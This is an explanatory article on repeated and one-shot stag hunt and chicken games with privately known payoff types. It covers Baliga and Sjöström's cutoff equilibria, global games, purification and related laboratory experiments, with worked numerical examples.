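# Repeated two-player games with private types: chicken and stag hunt when preferences are hidden

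## The two games and the private type

Stag hunt and chicken are standard examples in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In each game, two players choose between two actions at the same time. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go after a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing, so each hunter wants to do what the other does. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves they crash, so each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

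Political scientists use both games to model conflict between states. Stag hunt fits an arms race that neither side wants, where each arms out of fear of the other. Chicken fits a crisis in which one side pushes forward because it expects the other to back down. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who contrasts the First World War, an unwanted spiral of hostility, with the Second, a failure to deter Hitler.

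In either game, a player has to guess what the other will do, which depends partly on what the other wants. Governments and drivers do not always reveal what they want, sometimes for good reason. Game theorists use the term "type" for what a player knows about their own payoffs that the other player does not.

### One matrix for both games

Baliga and Sjöström use one payoff matrix for both games, with two actions, hawk and dove. In stag hunt, dove means hunting the stag and hawk means chasing the hare. In chicken, dove means swerving and hawk means driving straight on. The matrix shows one player's payoff, with that player's action at the left.

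| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | h − c | h |
| **Dove** | −d | 0 |

The number h is the player's gain from playing hawk, and it can be negative. It is the player's type and may differ between the two players. The numbers c and d are the losses a player suffers when the opponent plays hawk, c if the player also plays hawk and d if the player plays dove. Both are positive, the same for each player, and known to both. The payoff when both play dove is set to zero, and the other payoffs are measured relative to it.

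Playing hawk instead of dove changes a player's payoff by h against a dove and by h − c + d against a hawk. The second amount is positive when h is above c − d, so the player's best replies depend on where h lies relative to 0 and to c − d.

| Where h lies | Best reply to hawk | Best reply to dove | The game, if both players' h lies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| c − d < h < 0 | hawk | dove | stag hunt |
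| 0 < h < c − d | dove | hawk | chicken |
| above both 0 and c − d | hawk | hawk | prisoner's dilemma, if also h < c |
| below both 0 and c − d | dove | dove | no conflict |

A stag hunt needs d above c, and chicken needs c above d, so a given pair of costs allows only one of the two. Baliga and Sjöström's own definition omits the third row's condition, h < c, but the dilemma depends on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players choose hawk even though both would prefer mutual dove. If h exceeds c, both players prefer mutual hawk to mutual dove, so there is no dilemma.

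If c = 1, d = 3 and h = −1 for both players, the game is a stag hunt. Against a hawk, playing hawk gives −2 and playing dove gives −3, so hawk is better. Against a dove, playing hawk gives −1 and playing dove gives 0, so dove is better. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other. Without randomising, the players have two such equilibria, one where both play hawk and get −2 each, and one where both play dove and get 0 each.

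Now take c = 3, d = 1 and h = 1. Against a hawk, hawk pays −2 and dove −1; against a dove, hawk pays 1 and dove 0. Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, which is chicken, and the two equilibria each have one hawk, who gets 1, and one dove, who gets −1. (Both examples also have an equilibrium in which each player plays hawk with probability one half.)

If p is the probability that the other player chooses hawk, the gain from choosing hawk over dove is h + (d − c)p. Economists call the actions strategic complements when this gain rises with p, which happens when d is above c, and strategic substitutes when it falls with p, which happens when c is above d. If h is high or low enough, a player prefers the same action in a single round for every value of p. With c = 3 and d = 1, a player whose h is above 2 always prefers hawk in a single round and is a dominant hawk, while a player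 whose h is below 0 always prefers dove and is a dominant dove.

Even when both players know every payoff, theory does not settle which equilibrium they will reach. One common criterion, risk dominance, selects mutual hawk in the stag hunt when the two players' values of h add up to more than c − d, and mutual dove when they add up to less. In chicken, it selects the equilibrium in which the more hostile player is the hawk. Both worked examples are ties under this criterion, so it selects neither equilibrium.

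### Harsanyi's lottery

Suppose the two drivers do not know each other's h. Whether the first driver should swerve depends on what she thinks his h is. It also depends on what she thinks he believes about hers, since he will swerve if he thinks she is a dominant hawk, and on what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi blamed this infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games.

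Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided the regress by adding a lottery to the game. Before play begins, nature (the theorists' name for chance) draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that both players know. Each player sees only their own type, much as a card player sees only their own hand but knows the deck and the rules. The distribution fixes what each type believes about the other player, and both players can work that out, so the endless chain of beliefs no longer needs separate treatment.

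Harsanyi's approach assumes that both players start from the same distribution over types, but two rival governments may well start from different ones. Harsanyi knew this, and treated players with inconsistent beliefs as a separate and harder case.

A private type can describe more than a player's preferences. A player may also be unsure whether the other has a certain action available. Harsanyi showed that this reduces to uncertainty about payoffs, because an unavailable action is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. In chicken, a driver whose steering wheel has come off can therefore be modeled as a driver who would find swerving unbearable.

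When players have private types, a strategy is a plan that names an action for every type the player might have had. Even if a player knows that her h is −1, her strategy also says what she would do if it were 2, because the other player does not know her h and has to consider both cases to choose well.

In a two-type example with the same stag hunt costs, c = 1 and d = 3, each player's h is independently −1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The second type is a dominant hawk. If the other player plans to play dove at h = −1 and hawk at h = 2, the probability of facing hawk is 0.2. A player with h = −1 then expects −0.6 from dove (a one-in-five chance of losing 3) and −1.2 from hawk. A player with h = 2 expects 1.8 from hawk and −0.6 from dove. Each type therefore does best by following the same plan.

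That makes the pair of plans a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player has a plan for every type and each type does best given its beliefs about the other player's type. Checking each type separately is enough because a plan that is best for every type is also best on average before types are drawn, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* point out.

But "hawk, whatever my type" is also an equilibrium here. If the other player is certain to play hawk, a player with h = −1 gets −2 by playing hawk and −3 by not doing so. So hiding the types still leaves two equilibria. Removing one of them takes more uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström show that when types vary continuously and widely enough, the only equilibrium is for each player to play hawk when h is above some cutoff.

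### Playing more than once

Most rivals meet more than once, so theorists need a way to compare streams of payoffs. They weight each round's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the round before. A stream x₁, x₂, x₃, … is then worth (1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …). The factor 1 − δ turns the sum into a weighted average, so getting 1 in every round is worth 1. A patient player has δ near 1. δ can also represent the probability that there will be another round.

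Repetition lets players punish each other for breaking an agreement. In the earlier game of chicken, with c = 3, d = 1 and h = 1 for both players and all of it known, the players could agree to play dove in every round. If one of them plays hawk instead, that player must play dove against the other's hawk in every later round. The cheat gets 1 once and −1 in each round after that, an average of 1 − 2δ, while keeping the agreement gives 0. The threat therefore deters cheating as long as δ is at least one half. It is also credible, because one hawk and one dove is already an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by abandoning the punishment. Plans like this, which set off a lasting punishment after any departure, are called trigger strategies.

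A type's guaranteed payoff is the lowest long-run payoff the other player can hold it to, and it limits what threats can support. In this matrix, the worst the other player can do is play hawk every time, so the guaranteed payoff is the larger of h − c and −d. It is −2 in the stag hunt example and −1 in the chicken example.

The folk theorem for games with known payoffs covers any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that gives each player more than their guaranteed payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any such pair in an equilibrium in which every threat is worth carrying out.

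That result permits a very wide range of outcomes. In the stag hunt example, these include permanent peace, with a payoff of 0 for each player, and mixtures of peace and fighting with payoffs barely above −2. Hidden types complicate the result. Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games With Markovian Private Information*, show that much of it still holds when types keep changing, but *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (2015) describes public good games that have no equilibrium when players do not discount future payoffs.

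When types are hidden, a player can learn about the opponent's type from the opponent's actions, but what an action reveals depends on the opponent's plan. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires each type to play a best response after every history of play, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule where possible. Suppose nature draws each player's h from the two values above, −1 and 2, once for the whole relationship, and the first-round plan is dove at −1 and hawk at 2. The probability that the opponent has h = 2 then rises from 0.2 to 1 if the opponent plays hawk and falls to 0 if the opponent plays dove. If the plan were hawk for both types, the probability would stay at 0.2 after a hawk.

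The words "where possible" matter because Bayes' rule does not define a belief after an event of probability zero. If both types are supposed to play hawk, seeing a dove is such an event. The analyst must then supply a belief, and different beliefs can support quite different equilibria.

### What the analyst has to decide

"Hidden preferences" is not yet a model. Four decisions remain, and each changes what the players can learn.

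The examples so far assume that each player knows their own payoffs, a case that Escobar and Toikka call private values. The main alternative is the global game, in which each player gets only a noisy signal of the true matrix and can therefore learn about their own payoffs from the other's move. Suppose two states dispute an oil field and neither is sure how much oil there is. If one sends troops, the other learns something about its rival and perhaps something about the oil. If each state already knew its own h, it would learn only about its rival.

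The analyst also has to specify whether one player or both have a hidden type. In much of the work that *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) surveys, only one side does. For example, customers do not know what kind of firm they face, while everyone knows what the customers want. Two drivers or two armed states usually both have hidden types. Each then has to interpret the other's moves while considering what their own moves reveal, and the analysis quickly gets harder.

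Nature may draw types once or redraw them every round, and this determines whether a player's having been a hawk in one round is a reason to expect a hawk in the next. A leader's temperament probably lasts, but the need for a foreign success before an election comes and goes. Escobar and Toikka, in a draft of their paper, remark that nearly all the applied work they cite has types redrawn independently each period. With independent redraws, every round starts from the same beliefs, so the game is a repeated game in the strict sense and the standard tools apply. With fixed types, beliefs carry over from one round to the next, so the players face a different game in round five than in round one.

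Escobar and Toikka study the case between fixed types and types redrawn each round, in which a type tends to persist but can change. Suppose a type of 2 has a 0.9 probability of persisting into the next round. A player who has just identified an opponent's type as 2 should then expect to face it again with that probability, compared with 1 if types were fixed and 0.2 if they were redrawn. Their theorem requires that every type can eventually turn into every other, so it does not cover fixed types.

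Last, the two players' types may be independent or affiliated. If they are affiliated, a player's own h is evidence about the other's, so a more hostile player expects a more hostile opponent. Baliga and Sjöström suggest assuming independence when the uncertainty is about innate attitudes to conflict, and affiliation when it is about the value of something both sides want, such as the oil field.

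Affiliation can change a player's beliefs about the opponent considerably. Suppose the overall chance of h = 2 is still 0.2, but both players draw −1 with probability 0.75, both draw 2 with probability 0.15, and they draw one of each with probability 0.05 either way round. A player with h = −1 now puts the chance of facing a dominant hawk at 0.05/0.8, about 6%, and a player with h = 2 puts it at 0.15/0.2, or 75%. Under independence, both would put it at 20%. Affiliation links the two players' types within a round, while persistence links one player's types across rounds, so a model can have either without the other.

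### Unusual tastes and fixed plans

Much of the literature on repeated games uses a second kind of type, which has no real preferences and follows a set plan. The simplest version is a player committed to one particular action, such as a driver who never swerves. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, lists three names for it: action type, commitment type and behavioral type.

A dominant hawk does not necessarily play hawk in every round, since, as Mailath and Samuelson warn, a player may not keep repeating an action that is dominant in a single round. For example, with c = 3 and d = 1, a player with h = 2.5 is a dominant hawk. Two such players who know each other's types can still keep the peace with trigger strategies if δ is at least 5/6, because breaking it earns 2.5 once and then −0.5 in every later round, which is no better than earning 0 throughout.

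With δ = 0.9, h must be above 29 before a player would play hawk in every round against any opponent. Playing dove once lowers the player's payoff by at least h − 2. At most, it could make the opponent play dove instead of hawk in every later round, which would add 3 per round, or 27 in total after discounting. The threshold for a single round was 2. Many players with h between 2 and 29 look committed in one round but would bargain in a long relationship.

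Some plans cannot result from any h. Tit-for-tat, which starts with dove and then copies the opponent's last move, is a common choice for a commitment type, but Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that changing a player's round-by-round payoffs can directly produce only players who repeat one action throughout. They prove that in games of finite length, richer uncertainty about payoffs can produce any plan, including tit-for-tat. However, their construction relies on players who do not know their own payoffs, and they leave open how much of it still works when players do. So for players who know their own h, a tit-for-tat type remains an extra assumption that needs separate justification.

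### When a fixed type is modelled as redrawn

Getting one of these decisions wrong can make a model's results wrong without any obvious sign of error. In the stag hunt with types −1 and 2, if the types are in fact fixed and the opponent has h = 2, the opponent plays hawk in every round. A player with h = −1 who understands the situation plays dove once, loses 3, learns her opponent's type, and then plays hawk, losing 2 a round. Over ten rounds she loses 21, ignoring discounting.

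If her model instead has nature redraw types every round, she still puts the chance of another hawk at 0.2 after the first one, because last round's type has no bearing on this one's. Dove still has the highest expected payoff, at −0.6, so she plays it again and loses another 3. After ten rounds she has lost 30 and still forecasts a 20% chance of hawk in the eleventh. Under her model, the probability of ten hawks in a row was about one in ten million, compared with one in five under fixed types.

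The symptom is a belief that does not change as evidence accumulates. Mailath and Samuelson describe something similar in repeated games without types, where standard theory gives a firm's customers no reason to think high quality more likely next time, however often the firm has delivered it. A Bayesian who keeps getting informative signals about something fixed will eventually learn it, and a model that rules this out has usually done so by assumption. The motive for this shortcut is understandable. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Fershtman and Pakes, 2012) describes markets with persistent private information as important in practice and difficult to analyse.

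The opposite mistake, believing that types are fixed when they are redrawn each round, is also harmful. After the first hawk, the victim concludes that the opponent is permanently hostile, and both players settle into hawk. In any round the chance that at least one player draws h = 2 is 36%, so peace lasts five rounds only about one time in nine. Players who knew that types were redrawn could have returned to dove in the next round. Past play helps to distinguish the two cases, since fixed types produce long runs of hawk from the same player and redrawn types produce scattered hawks, although retaliation also produces runs.

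## Solving one round of stag hunt

In a single round, a player has no past play to learn from and can judge the other only by the distribution of types. Suppose d > c, as in stag hunt, and both players draw h independently from the same continuous distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that h ≤ x. The gain from playing hawk is still h + (d − c)p, where p is the chance of facing a hawk.

### The cutoff

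Because types are independent, a player can't infer anything about the other's h from their own. So p is the same for every type, and the gain rises one for one with h. Whatever the other player plans to do, dove is better below some value of h and hawk is better above it. Every best reply is therefore a cutoff strategy, and every equilibrium is a pair of cutoff strategies.

If the other player's cutoff is x, then p = 1 − F(x), and the gain is zero at h = −(d − c)(1 − F(x)). That value is the best reply to x. It falls when x falls, so a player who expects more hawks plays hawk more readily. Two players who draw from the same distribution must also have the same cutoff. If one of them had the lower cutoff, she would be the likelier hawk, and the other would then need a cutoff below hers. The common cutoff h* solves

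h* + (d − c)(1 − F(h*)) = 0.

Affiliated types complicate this because p then depends on the player's own h. This causes no difficulty if the other player uses a cutoff, because p then rises with h and the gain from hawk rises even faster. It is harder to rule out equilibria in which neither player uses a cutoff. Baliga and Sjöström rule them out under a condition that also guarantees a single equilibrium, but in their conclusion they write, without this condition, that all equilibria have cutoffs whenever actions are strategic complements.

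Less hostile players can fight in cases where more hostile players would not. Suppose d − c = 2, and the two players' values of h are either both very close to −1.5 or both very close to −0.5. The less hostile players, those near −1.5, can all play hawk, since each expects a hawk and gains about 0.5 by matching it. The more hostile players, those near −0.5, can all play dove, since each expects a dove and would lose about 0.5 by playing hawk.

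### When only one equilibrium is left

Even with independent types, the cutoff equation can have several solutions. For example, if d − c is still 2, and h is spread evenly between −1.1 and −0.9 for 90% of players and between −2.5 and 0.5 for the other 10%, then cutoffs of about −0.04, −1 and −1.96 all solve the equation. About 2% of players play hawk at the cutoff near −0.04, and about 98% do at the one near −1.96. Although types are hidden, most players are so alike that the original coordination problem remains.

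Baliga and Sjöström's theorem guarantees exactly one equilibrium when types are independent and the density of h is everywhere below 1/(d − c). The slope of the best reply is d − c times the density, so under this condition it is always less than one. If one player lowers their cutoff by 0.1, the other responds by lowering theirs by less than 0.1. Suppose there were two equilibria, and player 1's cutoffs in them were 0.1 apart. Player 2's cutoffs, as best replies to those, would be less than 0.1 apart. Player 1's cutoffs, as best replies to player 2's, would then be closer still, which contradicts their being 0.1 apart.

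When d − c = 2, the density has to stay below 0.5. In the example with three solutions, it is above 4.5 near −1.

The condition also implies that some players have a dominant action. Types without one lie between c − d and 0, an interval of length d − c. Because the density is below 1/(d − c), the probability that a player's type falls in this interval is less than 1.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Baliga and Sjöström mention that when both dominant hawks and dominant doves are possible, the equilibrium is also unique if F is concave. For independent types, concavity means that higher values of h are never more common than lower ones.

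### Two spirals

The players can also reach the equilibrium by reasoning in steps, each time ruling out actions that a type could not sensibly choose given the actions that remain. If types are uniform on [−1.9, 0.2] and d − c is again 2, dominant hawks, whose h is above 0, make up 9.5% of players. There are no dominant doves, because they would need an h below −2.

In the first round of reasoning, only the dominant hawks are sure to play hawk. Both players can work that out, so in the second round each puts the chance of facing a hawk at 9.5% or more. The gain from playing hawk is then at least h + 0.19, so every type above −0.19 plays hawk. That raises the minimum chance of facing a hawk to 18.6%, so every type above −0.37 plays hawk. The process continues until the fifteenth round, when every type plays hawk.

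If c = 1 and d = 3, a player with h = −1.9 now gets −2.9, although two such players would each get 0 if both played dove. Playing hawk is still correct, because a player who is the only one to play dove gets −3.

With the wider distribution [−2.5, 0.2], 7.4% of players are dominant hawks and 18.5% are dominant doves. The dominant doves start a second spiral in the opposite direction. Since they never play hawk, the chance of facing a hawk is at most 81.5%, so every type below −1.63 plays dove, which lowers the maximum further. The two spirals meet at the solution of the cutoff equation, h* = −0.57, where about 29% of players play hawk.

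| Round of reasoning | Types on [−1.9, 0.2]: hawk above | Types on [−2.5, 0.2]: hawk above | Types on [−2.5, 0.2]: dove below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −1.63 |
| 3 | −0.37 | −0.26 | −1.36 |
| 5 | −0.71 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −1.42 | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| 15 | everyone | −0.56 | −0.59 |

The difference between 29% and 100% comes from a small group of very peaceful players, the dominant doves. When types are uniform and the density condition holds, the cutoff equation implies that the share of players who play hawk equals the dominant hawks' share of all dominant types, which here is 7.4 out of 25.9, or 29%. If there were no dominant doves, everyone would play hawk, and if there were no dominant hawks, no one would. Raising the stakes, d − c, from 2 to 2.2 reduces the number of dominant doves and raises the share of hawks from 29% to 40%.

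Very few dominant hawks can be enough to make everyone play hawk. If types are uniform on [−1, 0.01], only 1% of players are dominant hawks, and the density is about twice what the theorem allows. The spiral still reaches everyone by the seventh round, because there are no dominant doves to counteract it. In the earlier two-type example, 20% of players were dominant hawks, yet peace among the rest was still an equilibrium. A 20% chance of facing a hawk is enough to make types above −0.4 play hawk, but the spiral needs players with intermediate levels of hostility to spread, and in that example nobody had an h between −1 and 2.

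In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) trace the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that because some people enjoy conquest, others who would be content to live quietly must also attack to survive. They find the same reasoning in Thucydides' account of the war between Athens and Sparta. Envoys from Corcyra told the Athenians that Sparta was already preparing for war out of fear of Athens, while envoys from Corinth urged the Spartans to strike before Athens grew stronger.

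Historians often disagree about whether a given war began in greed or in fear, and the model suggests why the question is hard. In the [−2.5, 0.2] example, only about a quarter of the players who choose hawk are dominant hawks. The rest would have chosen dove if they had been sure of meeting a dove, but all of them take the same action. (Talk before play can sometimes stop the spiral, and so can the prospect of a second round.)

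### When one player is known to be more hostile

Two rivals often start with different reputations. Suppose player 1's type is uniform on [−2.5, 0.2] as before, but player 2's is uniform on [−2.2, 0.5], and both players know this. Player 1's cutoff is then −1.06 and player 2's is −0.94, and each is still the best reply to the other. If both players have h = −1, player 1, who has the more peaceful reputation, plays hawk and player 2 plays dove.

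Baliga and Sjöström explain that the less hostile player, here player 1, feels more threatened, and they describe that player as ending up more aggressive. This is true only for types between the two cutoffs. Overall, player 1 plays hawk less often than player 2, 47% of the time compared with 53%. When types are independent, the player with the lower cutoff always plays hawk less often, because each player's cutoff is −(d − c) times the probability that the other plays hawk.

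Both percentages are far above the 29% in the symmetric case. Shifting one player's distribution by 0.3 makes both players much more dangerous, including the one whose preferences did not change.

### Nearly identical types: global games

The global game with very little noise, which the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed in the early 1990s, is the opposite extreme from independent types. It also produces a unique equilibrium in stag hunt.

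van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use a version in which chasing the hare pays x for certain, while hunting the stag pays 1 if the other player joins in and 0 otherwise. If both players know x, and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. Suppose instead that each sees x with a little private noise, and that x can also fall outside that range. A player whose signal is well above 1 chases the hare whatever the other does. A player whose signal is just below 1 thinks there is a substantial chance that the other's signal is higher, so that player chases the hare too, and the argument works its way down.

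A matching argument starts with signals below 0, where hunting the stag is always better, and proceeds upward. A player at the cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, and so expects the other to hunt the stag with probability 1/2. Hunting the stag is then worth 1/2, so both arguments give a cutoff of x = 1/2. The risk-dominant equilibrium also changes at this point.

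Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the appeal of the safe choice with a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger also accepts and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Mutual acceptance is the better equilibrium, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure that the stranger will accept. They expect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

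In the matrix with c and d, the same reasoning sets p to one half at the cutoff, so h* = −(d − c)/2, or −1 when d − c = 2. This cutoff does not depend on the distribution F, provided that both kinds of dominant type are possible. This makes global games attractive to modelers and distinguishes them from the case of wide independent uncertainty, where the cutoff depends on F.

The two approaches can predict different actions for the same player. With types on [−2.5, 0.2], a player with h = −0.8 plays dove against an independently drawn opponent, because that opponent plays hawk only 29% of the time. If the opponent's type is almost identical, the same player plays hawk. The share of hawks then rises to 44%, but hawks hardly ever meet doves. When types are independent, 41% of encounters are between a hawk and a dove. With c = 1 and d = 3, the average payoff is slightly higher in the global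 game (−0.62) than with independent types (−0.75).

Between the extremes, affiliation has two opposing effects. It makes players expect opponents like themselves, which favors multiple equilibria, as a more concentrated distribution would. It also makes less hostile players expect less hostile opponents, which slows the spread of fear. Baliga and Sjöström show that the two effects cancel as the noise vanishes, so their theorem also covers the global game. In chicken the effects do not cancel, and several equilibria remain when types are nearly identical.

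Baliga and Sjöström prefer wide uncertainty for most applications, because vanishing noise means that each player knows the other's payoffs almost exactly. That is a strong assumption about two hostile governments, but the assumption fits the disputed oil field better if both sides can measure how much oil there is.

The equilibrium can be unique even when the noise is not tiny. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui 2024) uses a version with many players and normally distributed signals, where the limit on the noise is known. If the payoff everyone cares about has a variance of 0.5, the equilibrium is unique as long as the noise in each signal has a variance below about 1.9. With much noisier signals, players rely mostly on their shared prior, and multiple equilibria can return. In the same paper, players who do not know how good their signals are and judge each action by its worst case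 choose the safe action more often.

### In the laboratory

In the first uniform example, the theory requires players to carry out fifteen rounds of reasoning about each other's reasoning. Several experiments, mostly using the global game, have tested whether people behave as though they reason this way.

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) reports the cleanest two-player test. Hawk paid X whatever the other player did. Dove paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. X was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability, and each subject saw one of five private signals that narrowed it to two or three neighboring values. With either of the two highest signals, hawk paid more on average even if the other player was certain to choose dove. Three more steps of eliminating dominated choices leave only hawk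 at every signal. The prediction is therefore that subjects choose hawk even at the lowest signal, where it paid 54 on average and dove could have paid 80. Like the [−1.9, 0.2] example, the design included dominant hawks but no dominant doves.

Subjects played 50 rounds in groups of eight, with a new random partner each round. At the lowest signal they chose dove 33% of the time over the whole experiment and 12% of the time in the final rounds. So the unique equilibrium emerged, but it took about 30 rounds. The subjects' written comments showed no sign of iterated elimination. They seem to have learned to avoid dove after earning zero from it. When Cabrales and colleagues told both partners the value of X, subjects chose dove 62% of the time at X = 50.

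A second version had the same unique equilibrium, but subjects lost less by making a mistake. Of its eight groups with private signals, four converged to hawk at the lowest signal and two converged to dove. In the other two, subjects still chose dove 60% and 66% of the time. Elimination of dominated strategies depends only on which payoff is larger, so it can't explain why the two versions differed. Learning can explain it, because people learn more slowly when they lose less from their mistakes.

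Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018), in *When less information is good enough*, found results much more favorable to cooperation. Their subjects played 100 periods in cohorts of eight. Mutual dove paid 500, a lone dove got 100, and the safe payoff varied. Risk dominance predicts that subjects will switch to the safe choice when it pays more than 300. With private signals, individual switching points ranged from 289 to 511, so only the most cautious subject was below the predicted cutoff, and only slightly. Announcing the safe payoff made little difference, with switching points between 344 and 504. In both treatments, play approached the efficient cutoff of 500.

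A difference in design may explain part of the conflict. In the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, risk dominance favored hawk at every value of X, so subjects never met an easy case. In the later experiment, the safe payoff was sometimes so low that dove was clearly right, and success there may have encouraged subjects to try dove at higher values. Van Huyck and colleagues also report that cohorts that started with many cautious members settled on lower cutoffs, because the more hopeful members found too few partners and adjusted.

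With larger groups, the results are mixed even within one experiment. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, ran 25 sessions with 15 players each. Each player chose between a safe action, which paid 20 or 50, and a risky action, which paid Y if enough players chose it. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer players were needed. Players either knew Y or saw a private signal within 10 of it. The table compares the predicted cutoff with the average value of Y above which the risky action succeeded.

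| Safe payoff | Players needed when Y = 50 | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, Y known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The prediction is fairly accurate when the safe payoff is 20. When it is 50, subjects started taking the risk when Y was about 8 to 11 points below the predicted cutoff, close to the efficient cutoff of 50. The cutoffs moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. About 92% of inexperienced subjects' strategies were consistent with a sensible cutoff. Hiding Y raised the cutoff by only about 2.5 points. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), also reports that cutoffs were closer to the global-game solution under private information.

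Later work suggests that subjects may follow a simpler rule than the full theory, such as treating every possible share of risk-takers among the other players as equally likely and choosing the best reply. This rule and the global game make the same prediction when all players are alike. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used players with different payoffs to distinguish the two theories and found that the simple rule predicted individual choices better.

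People also differ in ways the standard model leaves out. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let subjects buy more precise signals. Subjects who bought high precision took the risky action at lower signals than the theory predicts, while those who chose low precision were more cautious than predicted.

These signal experiments all concern a payoff that the players largely share, so they are weak evidence about fear among players with independent types. *Knowing me, knowing you* (Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to hidden preferences. Subjects played stag hunt with changing partners and saw either both players' payoffs or only their own. Those who saw both were initially more likely to reach the efficient outcome, and the information affected play in every round. Subjects learned their partner's action after each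 round, but this feedback did not make up for the missing payoffs.

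## Solving one round of chicken

When both players know every payoff, chicken has two equilibria in which one player plays hawk and the other plays dove. In the earlier example, where c = 3, d = 1 and h = 1 for both players, two identical drivers who have never met have no way to know which of these equilibria they are in. If each expects the other to swerve, they crash and get −2 each.

The third equilibrium is symmetric, with each player choosing hawk with probability one half. It is an equilibrium because a player is indifferent between hawk and dove when h = (c − d)p, which here means p = 1/2. The players crash a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −0.5.

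This equilibrium is hard to take literally. Drivers do not seem to toss coins, and an indifferent driver has no reason to choose hawk half the time rather than never. Each player's probability of playing hawk also depends on the other player's preferences instead of their own. If player 1's h rises to 1.5, player 2 has to play hawk more often, 75% of the time, to keep player 1 indifferent. Player 1 still plays hawk half the time, despite wanting to play it more than before.

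### The cutoff

Now suppose that each player's h is private and drawn independently from the distribution F. As in the stag hunt, every best reply is a cutoff strategy. If the other player's cutoff is x, the best reply is a cutoff of (c − d)(1 − F(x)). This falls when x rises, because a player who expects fewer hawks plays hawk more readily. A cutoff that both players share must solve

h* = (c − d)(1 − F(h*)).

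If c − d is still 2 and h is uniform on [−0.5, 2.5], then 1 − F(h*) is (2.5 − h*)/3, and the solution is h* = 1. Half the players have an h above 1 and play hawk, so a quarter of meetings are crashes.

Those are the same frequencies as in the coin-tossing equilibrium, but here each player's h determines their choice. A player with h = 1.3 always plays hawk, and one with h = 0.7 always plays dove. The average payoff is also higher, −0.125 instead of −0.5, because the players who choose hawk are the ones who gain most from it.

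### Purification

The frequencies stay the same if the range of types shrinks around 1. With h uniform on [0.99, 1.01], there is still an equilibrium with a cutoff of 1, and half the players still play hawk. A driver's choice looks like a coin toss to an opponent who cannot see such small differences. The driver has a definite but weak reason for it, since h differs from 1 by at most 0.01.

Harsanyi proved in 1973 that this works in almost every game with finitely many players and actions. He added small, independent, private disturbances to each player's payoffs in a game with known payoffs. For any equilibrium of the original game, the disturbed game has an equilibrium in which almost every type has one best action and each action occurs about as often as in the original. These frequencies converge to the original ones as the disturbances shrink to zero. Game theorists call this the purification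 theorem, because a "pure" strategy is one without randomising.

The theorem removes the first two objections to the coin-tossing equilibrium. Players need not randomise, and the right share of them choose hawk because they prefer it. The third objection remains, because if player 1's h is very close to 1.5 and player 2's is very close to 1, player 2 still plays hawk 75% of the time in the purified version.

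Private payoffs also rule out some behavior that indifference would allow. Suppose player 1 privately sees whether it is raining, which affects nobody's payoff, and it rains half the time. If h is known to be exactly 1, "hawk when it rains" is as good a plan for her as any other. With any private spread in h, almost every type strictly prefers one action and ignores the weather. Barton (2026) proves a general version of this in *(Ab)using Indifference*. In one round of chicken, player 1 still plays hawk half the time, because half her types prefer it. But Barton shows that some well-known equilibria in models of communication and repeated play need indifferent players to act on irrelevant private information, and those equilibria disappear when payoffs have a private spread.

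### Deterrence by fear

With wide uncertainty, the players can again reach the equilibrium by eliminating actions step by step. In the example on [−0.5, 2.5], one player in six is a dominant hawk, with h above 2, and one in six is a dominant dove, with h below 0. A player with h = 0.2 would like to play hawk against a dove. But her opponent plays hawk with probability at least 1/6, which lowers her expected payoff from playing hawk by at least 2 × 1/6 = 0.33, more than the 0.2 she could gain. So she plays dove, as does every type below 0.33.

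Strong types benefit from this. At first, a player with h = 1.6 can be sure only that the dominant doves will swerve, so he might face a hawk five times in six, and playing hawk would then be a mistake. Once he realizes that every type below 0.33 will swerve, the chance of a hawk is at most 72%, and hawk is right for every type above 1.44. Fear of these hawks then makes types slightly above 0.33 swerve too. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by fear."

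| Round of reasoning | Dove below | Hawk above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
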